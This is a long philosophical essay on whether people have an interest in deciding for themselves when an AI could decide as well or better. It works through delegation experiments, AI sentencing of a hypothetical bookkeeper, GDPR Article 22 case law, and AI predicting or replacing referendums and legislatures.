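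That ranking is some evidence against the view that people mainly want the last word. Like the assistant that books what the singer would have chosen, an AI that reasons as its user would, but which she can't alter, gives her something close to Sen's indirect liberty without any control. However, respondents had to rank the AIs even if they would always have kept the decision, and they paid nothing to prefer one over another. They may also have worried about *where* each AI fails, even though the AIs were equally accurate on average, and people may find it easier to spot mistakes in reasoning that resembles their own.

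### Decisions people would rather hand over

Many people are glad to give up a decision. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary of research at an economics institute in Kreuzlingen, Switzerland, describes an experiment in which people could choose between lotteries themselves or let an algorithm choose. From the start, most were happy to delegate to an algorithm that maximised the expected payout. Noticeably fewer delegated to one that tried to follow the preferences shown in their earlier choices while avoiding obvious mistakes. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices wasn't the main reason for the difference.

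This is nearly the reverse of the ranking for kidneys and car accidents. A plausible explanation is that most people think a choice between money lotteries, unlike a moral dilemma, has a best answer, so they see no point in having an algorithm copy their own habits when it chooses a lottery. If so, the value people put on deciding depends heavily on whether they think the right decision could be the same for everyone. The average premium in one kind of task is weak evidence about the premium in another.

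But people don't always want to keep moral decisions either. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. In the basic version, participants chose between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven children. The net was the default, so participants had to switch to help the seven. The researchers carried out the choice for one participant in ten. Before choosing, half the participants could delegate the decision to another participant, and the other half could delegate it to an AI. Those who delegated would never find out which donation was made.

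Participants delegated significantly more often to an AI than to a person, whether they were deciding which donation to make or which one to "destroy". The experimenters used whatever the human delegate had decided anyway, so the difference didn't come from wanting to spare another person a hard choice.

Hüholt and Szech think participants were partly trying to shift responsibility. Participants rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they had the option of delegating to it, particularly if the donation was real. Since nobody had told them how good the AI was, they could believe whatever made delegating easier to justify. For these people, deciding had negative value. Wishful thinking about an AI lowers the measured value of deciding, just as overconfidence in oneself raises it, so willingness to delegate is no easier to interpret than refusal.

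Handing over a decision can also change how other people respond to it. In *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), lenders in a game could let a person or an algorithm decide for them, and they were more willing to delegate to the algorithm than to a person. Borrowers repaid less often when the lender had delegated, and least often when an algorithm had decided, even though the financial incentives were the same. The borrowers' explanation was that the lender had put in too little effort and involvement. The husband who chooses his wife's present himself also shows that he took trouble, but a lender who makes the decision herself to show effort is doing it to protect her repayments.

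In all three comparisons between human and AI delegates, people preferred the AI. Delegating to a person may feel like letting someone else take charge, which the philosopher Owens thinks people have reason to dislike. Software might not provoke this feeling, because people don't see it as having authority. If so, people in experiments with human agents pay partly to avoid being subject to another person, and experimenters can't assume that they would pay as much to keep a decision from an AI.

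### From a preference to an interest

If part of the premium remains after every correction for overconfidence and distrust, people would want to decide for its own sake. It wouldn't follow that deciding is good for them, which Raz's sense of having an interest requires. People will pay for things that do nothing for their well-being. A superstitious traveller, for example, may pay extra to avoid a room on the thirteenth floor, although he would sleep just as well there.

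Some philosophers think a person's life goes better whenever she gets what she wants, at least if she is well informed. On that view, the principals who paid to keep their projects had an interest in deciding, and the premium is a fair measure of it. But the view also implies that people who are happy to delegate have no such interest, and it treats the wish to decide like any other preference, such as wanting a window seat. Other philosophers think some things are good for people whether or not they want them. If deciding is one of these things, Hüholt and Szech's participants may have lost something even though they were relieved. The case for the interest would then have to be based on what deciding contributes to a life, as in Raz's argument about self-creation, and the premium would be only suggestive evidence.

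A real interest may still be too weak to put others under a duty. The experiments can't settle whether this one is strong enough, because their rules gave the principal the right to decide before anyone measured what it was worth to her. If the experimenter had broken the rules and given her project to the agent, she could have complained even if she had valued the decision at nothing, just as the homeowner could if her painter chose the colour without asking.

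The size of the premium therefore doesn't settle whether people have a right to decide. The measurements are more useful for estimating the normalized value that Scanlon thinks people rely on when they argue about rules. If hardly anyone would give up a penny to keep control of their meeting schedule, it is hard to argue that an interest in deciding requires employers to leave them that control. If most people would accept noticeably worse results to choose their own medical treatment, that is a good reason to take the interest seriously when designing hospital rules. To make such estimates, experimenters would have to measure the premium for these specific decisions, since quiz bets and imaginary projects are poor substitutes.

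The experiments also bear on Murphy's doubts about the authority interest in promising. Most of Bartling's participants gave up something to keep a decision, which shows that the reluctant driver's attitude isn't just a philosopher's invention. But they kept both authority and effective control, since the computer carried out whatever they decided, and Murphy could say that they wanted only control. An experimenter could test this by convincing people that a partner would follow their instructions even without promising to, then letting them bid for his promise, which would give them authority but no additional control.

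## A defendant judged by a machine

Unlike the participants in those experiments, a defendant awaiting her sentence never had a decision she could keep for herself. Suppose a bookkeeper has pleaded guilty to stealing from her employer, and the law allows anything from probation to three years in prison. Her court uses an AI system that, like its judges, would pass the right sentence in 90 cases out of 100. The system's mistakes and the judges' are equally serious and fall equally on every group of defendants. The system sentences her to 18 months in prison.

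The defendant's sentence was never hers to decide, so she could complain only that no person decided it. An interest in having a person decide about you differs from an interest in deciding for yourself, and either can be satisfied without the other. A judge who refused to hear her would still be a person deciding about her. If the court let her choose between the judge and the system, and she chose the system, she would have made a decision, but no person would sentence her. So even if Owens is right about promises and Raz is right about autonomy, neither has shown that anyone owes her a human judge.

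### The right to a better decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds no general justification for such a right. People design every automated system and choose the data it learns from, so he argues that the right means something only if it requires human judgment after the system has reached a verdict on someone. He considers four grounds for it: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the wider effects on society.

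Huq points out that American courts recognise no right to a correct verdict, only to a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low. Machines often make fewer errors than people do. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which found that replacing judges' release decisions with a model's could have cut the rate of repeat offending from 20 to 10 per cent. In the bookkeeper's case, the system and the judge are equally accurate, so accuracy supports neither side. Huq's view that people are owed a good decision, whoever or whatever makes it, then gives no reason to prefer the system, except perhaps speed or cost. But to reject a right to a human judge, he only has to show that the other grounds for it fail.

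One of these is the idea that everyone should have their day in court, even if it doesn't change the outcome. Huq looks for it in a defendant's right to choose a lawyer or represent herself. He thinks this right mainly protects her choice of who acts for her, since most defendants let lawyers speak for them. He is also unpersuaded by the broader claim that a state is legitimate only if people take part personally in its decisions, though he admits he can't fully answer it.

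Huq then denies that human judges always treat people with more dignity than machines do. In a busy court, a judge may assess the bookkeeper in public within minutes, and may simply dislike her. She might find an impersonal system less humiliating. She may hope that a human judge would be merciful, but nobody has a right to mercy. Huq suspects that the wish for a human judge is partly a habit, and that the next generation may find a machine's judgment ordinary even if it seems cold today.

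The case for human review looks better when a defendant knows something that the system doesn't. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that reviewers also introduce mistakes. Let q again be the system's accuracy, w the share of its mistakes that a reviewer corrects, and r the share of its right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Accuracy after review is

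q + w(1 − q) − rq,

so review helps only if w(1 − q) is greater than rq. If the bookkeeper's court had a reviewer who corrected three in ten of the system's mistakes but spoiled one in ten of its right decisions, the number of right sentences would fall from 90 in 100 to 84.

Huq's main example is the federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. The Supreme Court stopped treating them as binding in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is good evidence that discretion made sentences less consistent, but weaker evidence that it made them less accurate, because guidelines can be consistently too harsh. Huq concedes that judges may have been fitting sentences more closely to offenders, but he doubts it.

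He concludes that if a system is flawed, people are owed a better system, not a human to check it. The American law professor Cary Coglianese defends this conclusion in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He adds that many people like automated decisions. eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and customers who use the tool are more inclined to come back than those who never have a dispute. Coglianese thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. But people who are happy for software to settle a dispute over a purchase may still want a person to decide whether they go to prison.

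Both men accept that machines may be unsuited to fundamental choices of value. Huq has in mind decisions that officials make in large numbers and have plenty of past data on, such as predictions about who will reoffend. The bookkeeper's sentence also depends on how much punishment she deserves, which isn't a prediction, so applying Huq's argument to the whole sentence takes it further than he does.

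### Someone to bear the weight

Huq's doubts about dignity are mostly about how a decision feels to the person it affects. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that leaving a sentence to a machine can wrong a defendant even if experts agree that the sentence is correct. Where life or liberty is at stake, she thinks, dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision. (She lists Huq as an advocate of the right to a human decision, though he rejects it.) Her argument has four main premises:

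- Everyone is owed recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people are due simply as moral agents.
- A judge has duties to the particular defendant in front of her, as a doctor has to a patient.
- When someone with such duties makes a life-changing decision, respect requires her to "bear the moral weight". She must endorse the decision as right for this person, knowing what it will do to this person's life.
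- An AI can't do this, because it isn't self-conscious and doesn't share human vulnerability.

If all four premises are true, the court has failed to give the bookkeeper the respect it owes her, although 18 months is the right sentence. None of the premises is about accuracy, so the argument would apply equally to a system that was better than any judge. The fourth premise might be false of some future AI. Susienka replies that people would still have to ask whether to hand this duty to something that doesn't have the same relationships with them.

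Huq would have to reject the third premise. Accountability can't replace that premise. If the state compensated everyone the system sentenced wrongly, and a minister answered for its mistakes in parliament, the bookkeeper would still get nothing, because the system made no mistake about her. Equality doesn't explain her complaint either if the system sentences every defendant.

If her offence carried a mandatory sentence of 18 months, the judge would read out a number chosen by legislators who had never heard of her. On Susienka's view, such a law seems to deny her recognition just as the system does. Susienka could accept this, since people do object to mandatory sentences for treating everyone alike. But it would mean that human authorship isn't enough for recognition, because the legislators are moral agents who may have thought hard about the penalty without thinking about her.

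A human judge doesn't guarantee what Susienka wants either. The hurried judge whom Huq describes bears very little of the decision's weight. Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about another person ought not to leave us cold, so she would presumably say that this judge fails the bookkeeper too. A right to a human decision would then give many defendants only a chance of being taken seriously.

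However, a judge may be able to adopt a sentence that a system worked out as her own. Susienka objects to *reporting* an AI's conclusion without endorsing it. A judge who read the bookkeeper's file, listened to her and became convinced that 18 months was right would be endorsing it, just as the choir singer still makes the decision when she follows her medical adviser's recommendation. Susienka doubts this would work in practice, because people who supervise AI are unlikely to overrule it often. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

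If the judge in the bookkeeper's court made up her own mind in every case and her view always prevailed, 90 sentences in 100 would still be right. But if the system were right 95 times in 100, leaving the decision to the judge would produce five more wrong sentences in every 100 than leaving it to the system. Some defendants might then prefer the system. Susienka doesn't want to stop people from having AI judges if they want them, for example because human judges have a record of bias against people like them. A defendant who could waive her right to a human judge would have some decision authority after all, because she could choose whether a human or an AI sentenced her.

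Susienka also complains that AI judges people by statistics about others like them, and that we can't infer anything about an individual case from a probability. The second claim is too strong, since a 90 per cent chance of rain is a good reason to take an umbrella today. Human judges also rely on what they have seen of similar offenders. If the system overlooks something unusual about the bookkeeper, she has a complaint, but it is about accuracy.

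She also argues that judges who have to pass sentences themselves are likely to keep asking whether the punishments are just, while people who leave such questions to AI may stop feeling responsible for their society. This is a reason to keep human judges, but it doesn't show that the bookkeeper is owed a human judge, since the benefit goes to judges and the public. The argument is also partly about results, because judges who ask these questions may notice that a law is unjust.

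### Judges who don't know what is right

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) thinks that both sides have overlooked what she calls normative uncertainty, in which judges know all the facts of a case and still don't know what they ought to do. She uses this idea first against people who prefer human judges because humans can explain themselves.

In her example, Turner sees a driverless car heading for a crowded junction. She hacks into it and makes it swerve, saving the crowd but injuring Primo, a cyclist. Primo sues her, and the judge is torn between two theories of what judges should do. On one, Primo should win because nobody may use his body as a mere means of saving others. On the other, Turner should win because public necessity is a complete defence. The judge finds the theories equally plausible, and each implies that ruling the other way would be a serious mistake. Cox argues that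 he can rationally flip a coin but shouldn't admit it in his written opinion, because on *both* theories it would be wrong to rule for either party on the ground that a coin came up tails. So he gives the official reasons for whichever ruling the coin flip produced, rather than the reasons he acted on.

If conscientious judges sometimes don't give their real reasons, a machine's inability to give its own doesn't count in favour of a human. The example also raises a problem for Susienka, because the judge may feel the full weight of his ruling and answer for it in public, yet Primo and Turner never learn why one of them lost. If recognition requires honesty as well as seriousness, even a good judge may not provide it.

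Cox then argues, against Huq and Coglianese, that a right to a better decision is little comfort if nobody is sure what a better decision would be. Engineers usually build a system by fixing its rules or its objective in advance, which amounts to picking the most plausible theory and acting as if it were certainly true. This ignores how much is at stake if the theory is wrong. Suppose the bookkeeper is the only carer of a disabled son. The designers are 90 per cent confident that sentences should reflect only the harm done, which would make prison right and probation slightly too lenient. They think there is a 10 per cent chance that the effect on her son matters greatly, which would make prison a terrible mistake. If a slight mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a terrible one as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 0.9 for probation and 10 for prison, but a system built on the most plausible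 theory would still send her to prison.

The numbers are comparable only if both theories measure mistakes on the same scale. Cox acknowledges that they may not, and that nobody has a general solution. She thinks a wise judge can still take such doubts into account when a particular defendant makes them apparent, but a system with a fixed objective can't.

Much of this no longer applies if we stipulate that the system is as accurate as a judge, because to pass the right sentence as often as she does, it must already cope with these doubts as well as she does. Cox's argument gives people a reason to question whether a real system is that accurate. Developers might test one against sentences that judges had passed, for example, but close agreement would show only that it resembled judges, including in their mistakes. The argument doesn't give people a reason to want a human instead of a system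 that is as accurate.

Cox doesn't claim otherwise. She notes that researchers are working on AI that remains uncertain about its objectives, and she suggests that judges could use machines to help think through questions of value. She would ask how much to decide at once, rather than whether humans or machines should decide. Self-driving cars need rules set in advance because there is no time to reflect before a crash. Courts may exist partly to confront hard cases, which is a reason to decide those cases one at a time. But a machine could do that too if it could reconsider its principles in each case.

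### What people think of robot courts

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether ordinary people think human judges are fairer than AI judges. In two experiments, participants rated the fairness of legal proceedings they read about. The proceedings varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the parties got a hearing, and how easy the decision was to interpret.

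Other things being equal, participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap narrowed when people had a hearing before the AI, and also when its decisions were easier to interpret. In some circumstances, participants thought the robot court was no less fair than a human one. The gap was related to beliefs that human judges decide more accurately and consider a case more thoroughly, rather than to qualities that people might think only humans have.

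This supports Huq more than Susienka. If participants had been convinced that the AI was just as accurate and thorough, much of their preference for a human might have disappeared. However, they were rating other people's cases, and someone facing prison may care more about who decides. Perceived fairness also isn't the same as respect, and Susienka could say that participants failed to notice that the AI couldn't give them respect. Huq could say that people insist on a human judge because they are used to having one. Still, the experiments suggest that much of what people want from a day in court is a chance to be heard and to understand the result.

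### What Article 22 protects

*The right to human decision* (2026) finds that many governments, including those of Canada, China and the United States, have endorsed human review of important AI decisions. The best-known legal version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, which has applied since 2018. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

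Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the right applies however accurate the automated decision is, and it doesn't protect anyone from a careless human. A rule that was only about accuracy would exempt systems that had proved better than people. Lawmakers did have accuracy in mind, though, and in the GDPR's preamble they ask organisations that profile people to use sound statistical methods and to reduce errors and discrimination.

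The history of the rule gives some support to human authorship. A 1978 French law barred courts from basing judgments of a person's conduct on automated profiles of their personality. When the European Commission proposed a forerunner of Article 22 in the early 1990s, it had a concern close to Susienka's, that officials would treat a computer's output as objective and give up their own responsibility.

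There are exceptions, however. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. These rules make sense if the purpose is to let people challenge decisions, but less sense if dignity requires a human to make the decisions.

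The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what counts as an automated decision in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A rejected loan applicant asked how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, since SCHUFA would have made no decision to explain and the lender wouldn't have known how the score was calculated.

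The judgment prevents organisations from avoiding Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer suggests. That fits the authorship view, since a person who merely passes on a score hasn't really decided anything. But the Court was worried about the gap because applicants would be unable to find out what had happened and challenge it. In February 2025 it explicitly linked explanation to challenge, in a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that he was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, so that he could use his right to contest the decision.

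In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would weaken the presumption that a person should decide, but people would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

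None of this would help the bookkeeper directly, because the GDPR doesn't cover criminal prosecutions. A separate EU directive on police and criminal justice bans fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, unless a law allows them and provides at least a right to human intervention. EU lawmakers wrote in the preamble to the AI Act of 2024 that AI may support judges but a human must make the final decision. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a computer-generated risk score can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Huq takes this to mean that a human judge must stay involved.

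If the right to contest a decision were all that mattered, a second machine could handle the bookkeeper's challenge. It could review her account of her son, check the first system's reasoning and change the sentence. European lawmakers instead required that a person be available. They may have assumed that no machine could do the job well. If they would still require a person after a machine had proved better at finding mistakes, they must think being heard by a human matters for its own sake.

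## Citizens and an AI that could predict their vote

The bookkeeper never had a say in her own sentence, but she may have helped elect the legislators who set its limits. As a citizen, she already decides how to vote, and a machine could take that decision from her.

Heidari and Mohseni use elections to explain why people should go on directing research even if AI is better at it. They consider the objection that an AI with a perfect understanding of human values could choose scientists' questions for them. They reply that even if an AI could predict the winner of an election with certainty, announcing the winner wouldn't replace the election. (Heidari discloses that the AI model Claude drafted the wording of this comparison from points she supplied, and that she then edited it. This is roughly the division of labour the paper recommends.)

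They argue that people partly settle what they care about by deliberating with one another, so a community's values aren't facts to be discovered. On this view, an election result has authority because citizens deliberated and voted. A prediction involves neither, so it lacks that authority even if it is correct.

Suppose a country is about to hold a referendum on damming an estuary. The dam would provide cheap electricity but flood the mudflats where a few villages gather shellfish. If an AI predicts the result a year ahead and the government cancels the campaign, most voters never hear from the villagers, and many never work out what they think. But suppose the government lets the campaign run and cancels only the vote. By the last evening, everyone has heard the arguments and made up their minds, and the AI can accurately predict how each person would vote. The community has deliberated,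 so a lack of deliberation can't be what is wrong with announcing the predicted result instead of holding the vote.

When an AI predicts a vote, the voters still haven't done anything. A woman who knows for certain that her colleague will promise her a lift tomorrow doesn't yet have a promise and can't hold him to it. Like a promise, a vote changes what people owe one another. Once the voters approve the dam, officials have a duty to build it, and its opponents have a duty not to sabotage it. The prediction is only evidence that the voters would create these duties. Enoch's point about hypothetical consent applies here too, because the voters haven't actually had their say.

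This explains why a prediction isn't a vote, but not why a country needs votes. Parliament could pass a law giving the AI's announcement the same effect as a referendum. Heidari and Mohseni would say that the announcement still lacked the authority of a vote, but someone who saw no point in voting would ask why that mattered. Ordinary elections let people check the count and change their minds in the polling booth. If the AI is certain to be right, neither is needed to get the result the voters would have chosen.

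### Why knowing best isn't enough

An AI that would choose *better* policies than the voters raises the question more sharply. Suppose the voters would approve the dam, but the AI rightly judges that the dam would do more harm than good. In *Democratic Authority*, the American philosopher David Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than the doctor's expertise, and most citizens have never consented to their government.

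Estlund calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he says that the step needs a further premise linking expertise to authority. Asking what makes the expert the boss shows only that such a premise is needed, not that none is true. Estlund insists in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that the question isn't rhetorical and can sometimes have a satisfactory answer. Nor does the question show that the voters should be in charge, because the villagers could ask the majority what makes *them* the boss. Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us".

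Estlund defends the majority by arguing that political authority needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, but a view can qualify even if it is mistaken. Even if the pope really knew God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt that he did, so his knowledge wouldn't justify coercing them. Caplan suspects that this comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it, since so much depends on whose objections count.

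Estlund's test rules out an AI if reasonable citizens could doubt that it knows best. Such doubts are likely in politics, because people who disagree about what makes a policy good will also disagree about how to judge the AI's record. Fabienne Peter notes in *Political Authority and Expertise* that sufficiently robust expertise is often unavailable on complex political issues. *Authority and Expertise* adds that in a pluralistic society, the citizens who have reason to obey experts at all may have reason to obey different ones. The villagers might do best by following an AI that prioritized the mudflats, and factory owners by following one that prioritized electricity prices, though the two AIs would recommend different decisions about the dam.

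But these are all doubts about whether anyone has the right kind of expertise. If an AI's record became so good that no reasonable person could question it, Estlund's test would no longer exclude it. His theory also leaves little room for an interest in deciding for its own sake. He argues that if only fairness mattered, a country could settle elections by tossing a coin, since nobody would have more influence over the result than anyone else. He concludes that democracy's authority depends partly on its doing better than chance. He compares it to a jury trial, where a jailer must not free a prisoner he privately knows to be innocent, because the trial was a reasonably reliable way of finding out. Similarly, a vote can bind people even when it is wrong, partly because votes tend to be right.

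In another paper, Estlund asks how robust the requirement of democracy would be if the alternatives performed *profoundly* better, which suggests that he still considers it an open question how much worse democracy's results could be before it stopped being required. Raz seems to have even less to say against the AI, since he thinks authorities are legitimate when they help people act on the reasons they already have. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that this leaves out the moral value of a procedure that includes everyone and gives them an equal voice. He also thinks that denying there are political experts is a weak defence of democracy, because it implies that experts would be entitled to rule if they existed.

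### How little one vote decides

Citizens might want to keep the vote because they have an interest in deciding. The philosopher Niko Kolodny distinguishes two things this could mean in his two-part article "Rule Over None" (2014). People may want political outcomes to match their own judgment, or they may want to influence those outcomes. If a woman opposes a proposed dam and voters reject it, the outcome matches her judgment even if the post office loses her ballot. If she persuades the government to build a smaller dam, she has influenced the outcome without getting the one she thinks best.

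An AI that predicts the vote produces the same outcomes as the vote, so it is just as good at giving people outcomes that match their preferences. If that match were all people wanted, they would lose nothing when the government cancelled the referendum. Anyone who thinks they would lose something must therefore appeal to an interest in influencing the outcome.

The trouble is that an ordinary voter has hardly any. Suppose that n other people vote, where n is even, and that each of them tosses a fair coin. One more voter decides the result only if the others tie, and the chance of this is

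C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ ≈ √(2/πn),

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways in which exactly half of them could vote yes. With a million other voters, the chance is about 0.0008, or one in 1,250.

Even this overstates the voter's chance of deciding the result. If each coin had a 51 per cent chance of landing on yes, the odds against a tie would be about 10⁹⁰ to one. More realistically, the voter may know only that support lies between 45 and 55 per cent, with every level in between equally likely. Her chance is then about one in 100,000.

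The formula for keeping a decision shows what this does to the case for voting. Let A be the value to her of deciding about the dam entirely by herself, and (q − p)V her average gain from the AI's better judgment. If a small chance of deciding is worth a proportionate share of A, she does better with a vote only if

0.0008A > (q − p)V.

If the AI's choice would make her just £1 better off on average, being sole ruler of the estuary would have to be worth more than £1,250 to her.

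People can also influence politics by campaigning, writing to newspapers and standing for office. But someone who wanted as much influence as possible might do better as an adviser to a dictator than as one voter among a million. An interest in influence also doesn't explain why votes should be equal, since each person would have a reason to want two. Kolodny concludes that democracy does not rest on people's interest in having outcomes match their choices or on their interest in influencing those outcomes.

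### Having nobody above you

On Kolodny's view, people want democracy because they don't want to be subordinate to other people. Roughly, people are subordinate to those who have more power over them, can count on their obedience, or receive more respect and deference. Giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence political decisions prevents one important kind of hierarchy. It doesn't matter that a voter has only a one in 1,250 chance of deciding about the dam, as long as nobody else has a better chance. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) quotes Kolodny's description of this ideal as "having no other individual as master".

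If Kolodny is right, equality explains the value of the vote without assuming that citizens have a separate interest in deciding. But few democracies let citizens decide policy directly. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that equality gives people good reasons to prefer elected governments to oligarchies and hereditary monarchies, but that elected officials' wide discretion between elections is inherently problematic. For example, a legislator who votes on the dam has far more say than the people who elected her.

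Kolodny answers in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that citizens can keep representatives beholden to the public if they choose both the representatives and their policies, and can contest what the representatives do. In *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence* (2025), Bistagnino questions whether this captures how representatives and citizens interact. The dispute matters because someone who objects to an AI on grounds of equality can't assume that politicians would be better. Three hundred legislators have more political power than other citizens, while an AI might put everyone, including the legislators, on the same level.

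Whether an AI that could predict votes would itself exercise power depends on who controls it. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that if the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, the power it gives is theirs. If the system acts on what it has learned for itself, too fast and on too large a scale for them to control, it may exercise power itself. He doesn't think it would need to be conscious or a moral agent. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar writes that people's relations with bots have so far been reducible to relations with the people behind them, though he expects generative AI could change this.

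If a company could retrain the AI that decided about the dam, the citizens would be subordinate to that company, even if it never used this power. Lazar gives a real example of private firms making a public decision. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities that wanted effective contact-tracing apps had to use a system built by Apple and Google. The companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but couldn't support manual contact tracing. Lazar thinks this wasn't their decision to make, whether or not they made it well, and someone who cares about equality can agree.

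An AI that nobody controls is harder to object to on these grounds. No citizen would have another person as master, and all would be equally powerless. The AI itself could arguably be their superior, since it would have power and people would obey it. But being ranked below other people is objectionable partly because of how people regard one another, and it isn't clear that a machine with no sense of its own rank could lower a citizen's rank. If it couldn't, Kolodny's theory would give citizens no reason to object, though they might still worry about being unable to remove the AI.

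The AI that only predicts the vote is a harder case still, because it preserves a kind of equal influence. If one more person had opposed the dam and tipped the balance, the AI would have announced a different result. Everyone's opinion counts once, as in a referendum. Kolodny could reply that people need an *opportunity* to influence decisions, and that having one's vote predicted isn't an opportunity to do anything. But then he would have to explain why that opportunity matters when nobody has more of it than anyone else, and an interest in deciding would explain it.

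### Deciding together

The calculation about ties assumes that each voter's interest is in deciding alone. But voters together are certain to settle the result, and perhaps their interest is in deciding together. Some philosophers hold that self-government is good in its own right, apart from preventing inequality. They think citizens can be joint authors of their political life, just as a person can be the author of her own life.

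Taking part in something with others can be worth more than a tiny fraction of doing it alone. A cellist in a large orchestra knows that the concert would sound much the same without her, yet she may value having helped perform it. If the hall played a flawless recording instead, the audience might hear a better performance, but she would still lose something by not playing.

The comparison fits people who lose votes less well. The cellist presumably wants the symphony to go well, whereas a villager who votes against the dam wants no part in flooding her mudflats. It sounds odd to call her an author of that result. She did take part in the decision, as an outvoted committee member does, and had the same chance as anyone else to persuade the others. That may be worth something to her, but it is considerably less than being an author of what happens.

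A country doesn't obviously have any well-being beyond that of its people, so on Raz's definition the joint interest would have to be each citizen's interest in deciding *with the others*. That interest could be too weak in any one person to put a government under a duty, but Raz allows that many people's interests can together ground a duty that none of them could ground alone. So an authority interest, extended to politics in this way, could still ground a duty even though one vote is very unlikely to decide the outcome. That doesn't prove that people have such an interest. Many citizens vote knowing they won't affect the result, which may show that they value taking part, but they may also vote out of duty or habit.

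### Authorizing what the AI decides

Slater (2025) develops a similar idea in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, published in the journal *Conatus*. The paper begins with the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected legislatures with groups of about 300 randomly chosen citizens. Each group would handle a single area of policy, and its members would serve staggered three-year terms. Guerrero thinks this could make laws better and more responsive to what people want. Slater points out that if only those things mattered, a good enough AI would be better still.

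Slater imagines an AI called Landru, which tracks public opinion, gives every citizen's view equal weight and proposes policies that people generally agree are better than the politicians'. Politicians start copying its proposals. When a politician later departs from its advice, with bad results, the public is outraged and votes in a referendum to hand all policy decisions to Landru. Slater thinks this society has lost something even though its laws are excellent. He compares it to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without being asked. The employer can feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture.

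Slater thinks the missing element is authorization, and he ties it to autonomy. On the view he draws from the philosopher Ben Colburn, autonomous people decide what is valuable and live by it, through decisions that make them responsible for how their lives go. Slater applies this to whole societies and concludes that citizens must authorize policies regularly, because autonomy is a feature of a life or a history and not of a single day. He also concludes that they must be informed, because people can't properly be responsible for policies if they know nothing about them or the reasons for them. It is therefore doubtful that a referendum every fifty years on whether to keep Landru would be enough, though Slater doesn't say exactly how often people must vote.

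Slater doesn't reject AI policymaking altogether. Landru could draft laws and explain its reasons, and the public could then vote on them. Ireland did something comparable when a citizens' assembly did the preparatory work for its abortion referendum. Not everybody would have to understand Landru's explanations, as long as some people did and could explain them to the rest. If Landru were a black box, nobody could explain its reasons, and in Slater's view the public couldn't authorize its decisions.

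It is hard to say how informed voters need to be. Slater himself mentions that voters are often uninformed about the issues, so a demanding standard would imply that they haven't authorized many of the laws they already live under. If voters only need to be able to find out, Landru could meet the standard by publishing explanations that almost nobody read. That is likely, because a voter who spends a weekend studying the dam has only a tiny chance of changing the result. Even perfectly informed citizens haven't authorized anything until they vote. Information may be necessary for authorization, but it doesn't explain why people have an interest in authorizing things.

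Landru's popularity doesn't amount to authorization either. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, distinguish descriptive legitimacy, which is the public's belief that someone is entitled to power, from normative legitimacy, which is the moral permissibility of that power. The two can differ, as when people thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came to light. Stone and Mittelstadt think the public is particularly likely to misjudge the legitimacy of automated systems, because these can seem objective and people stop questioning what they use every day. An AI that perfectly predicted a referendum would establish what the public would accept, but on this view that wouldn't make it legitimate to impose the result.

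Like Estlund, they deny that accuracy makes power legitimate. But they think good results can justify using illegitimate power. For example, apartheid South Africa was right to enforce its laws against murder, even though the regime had no right to rule.

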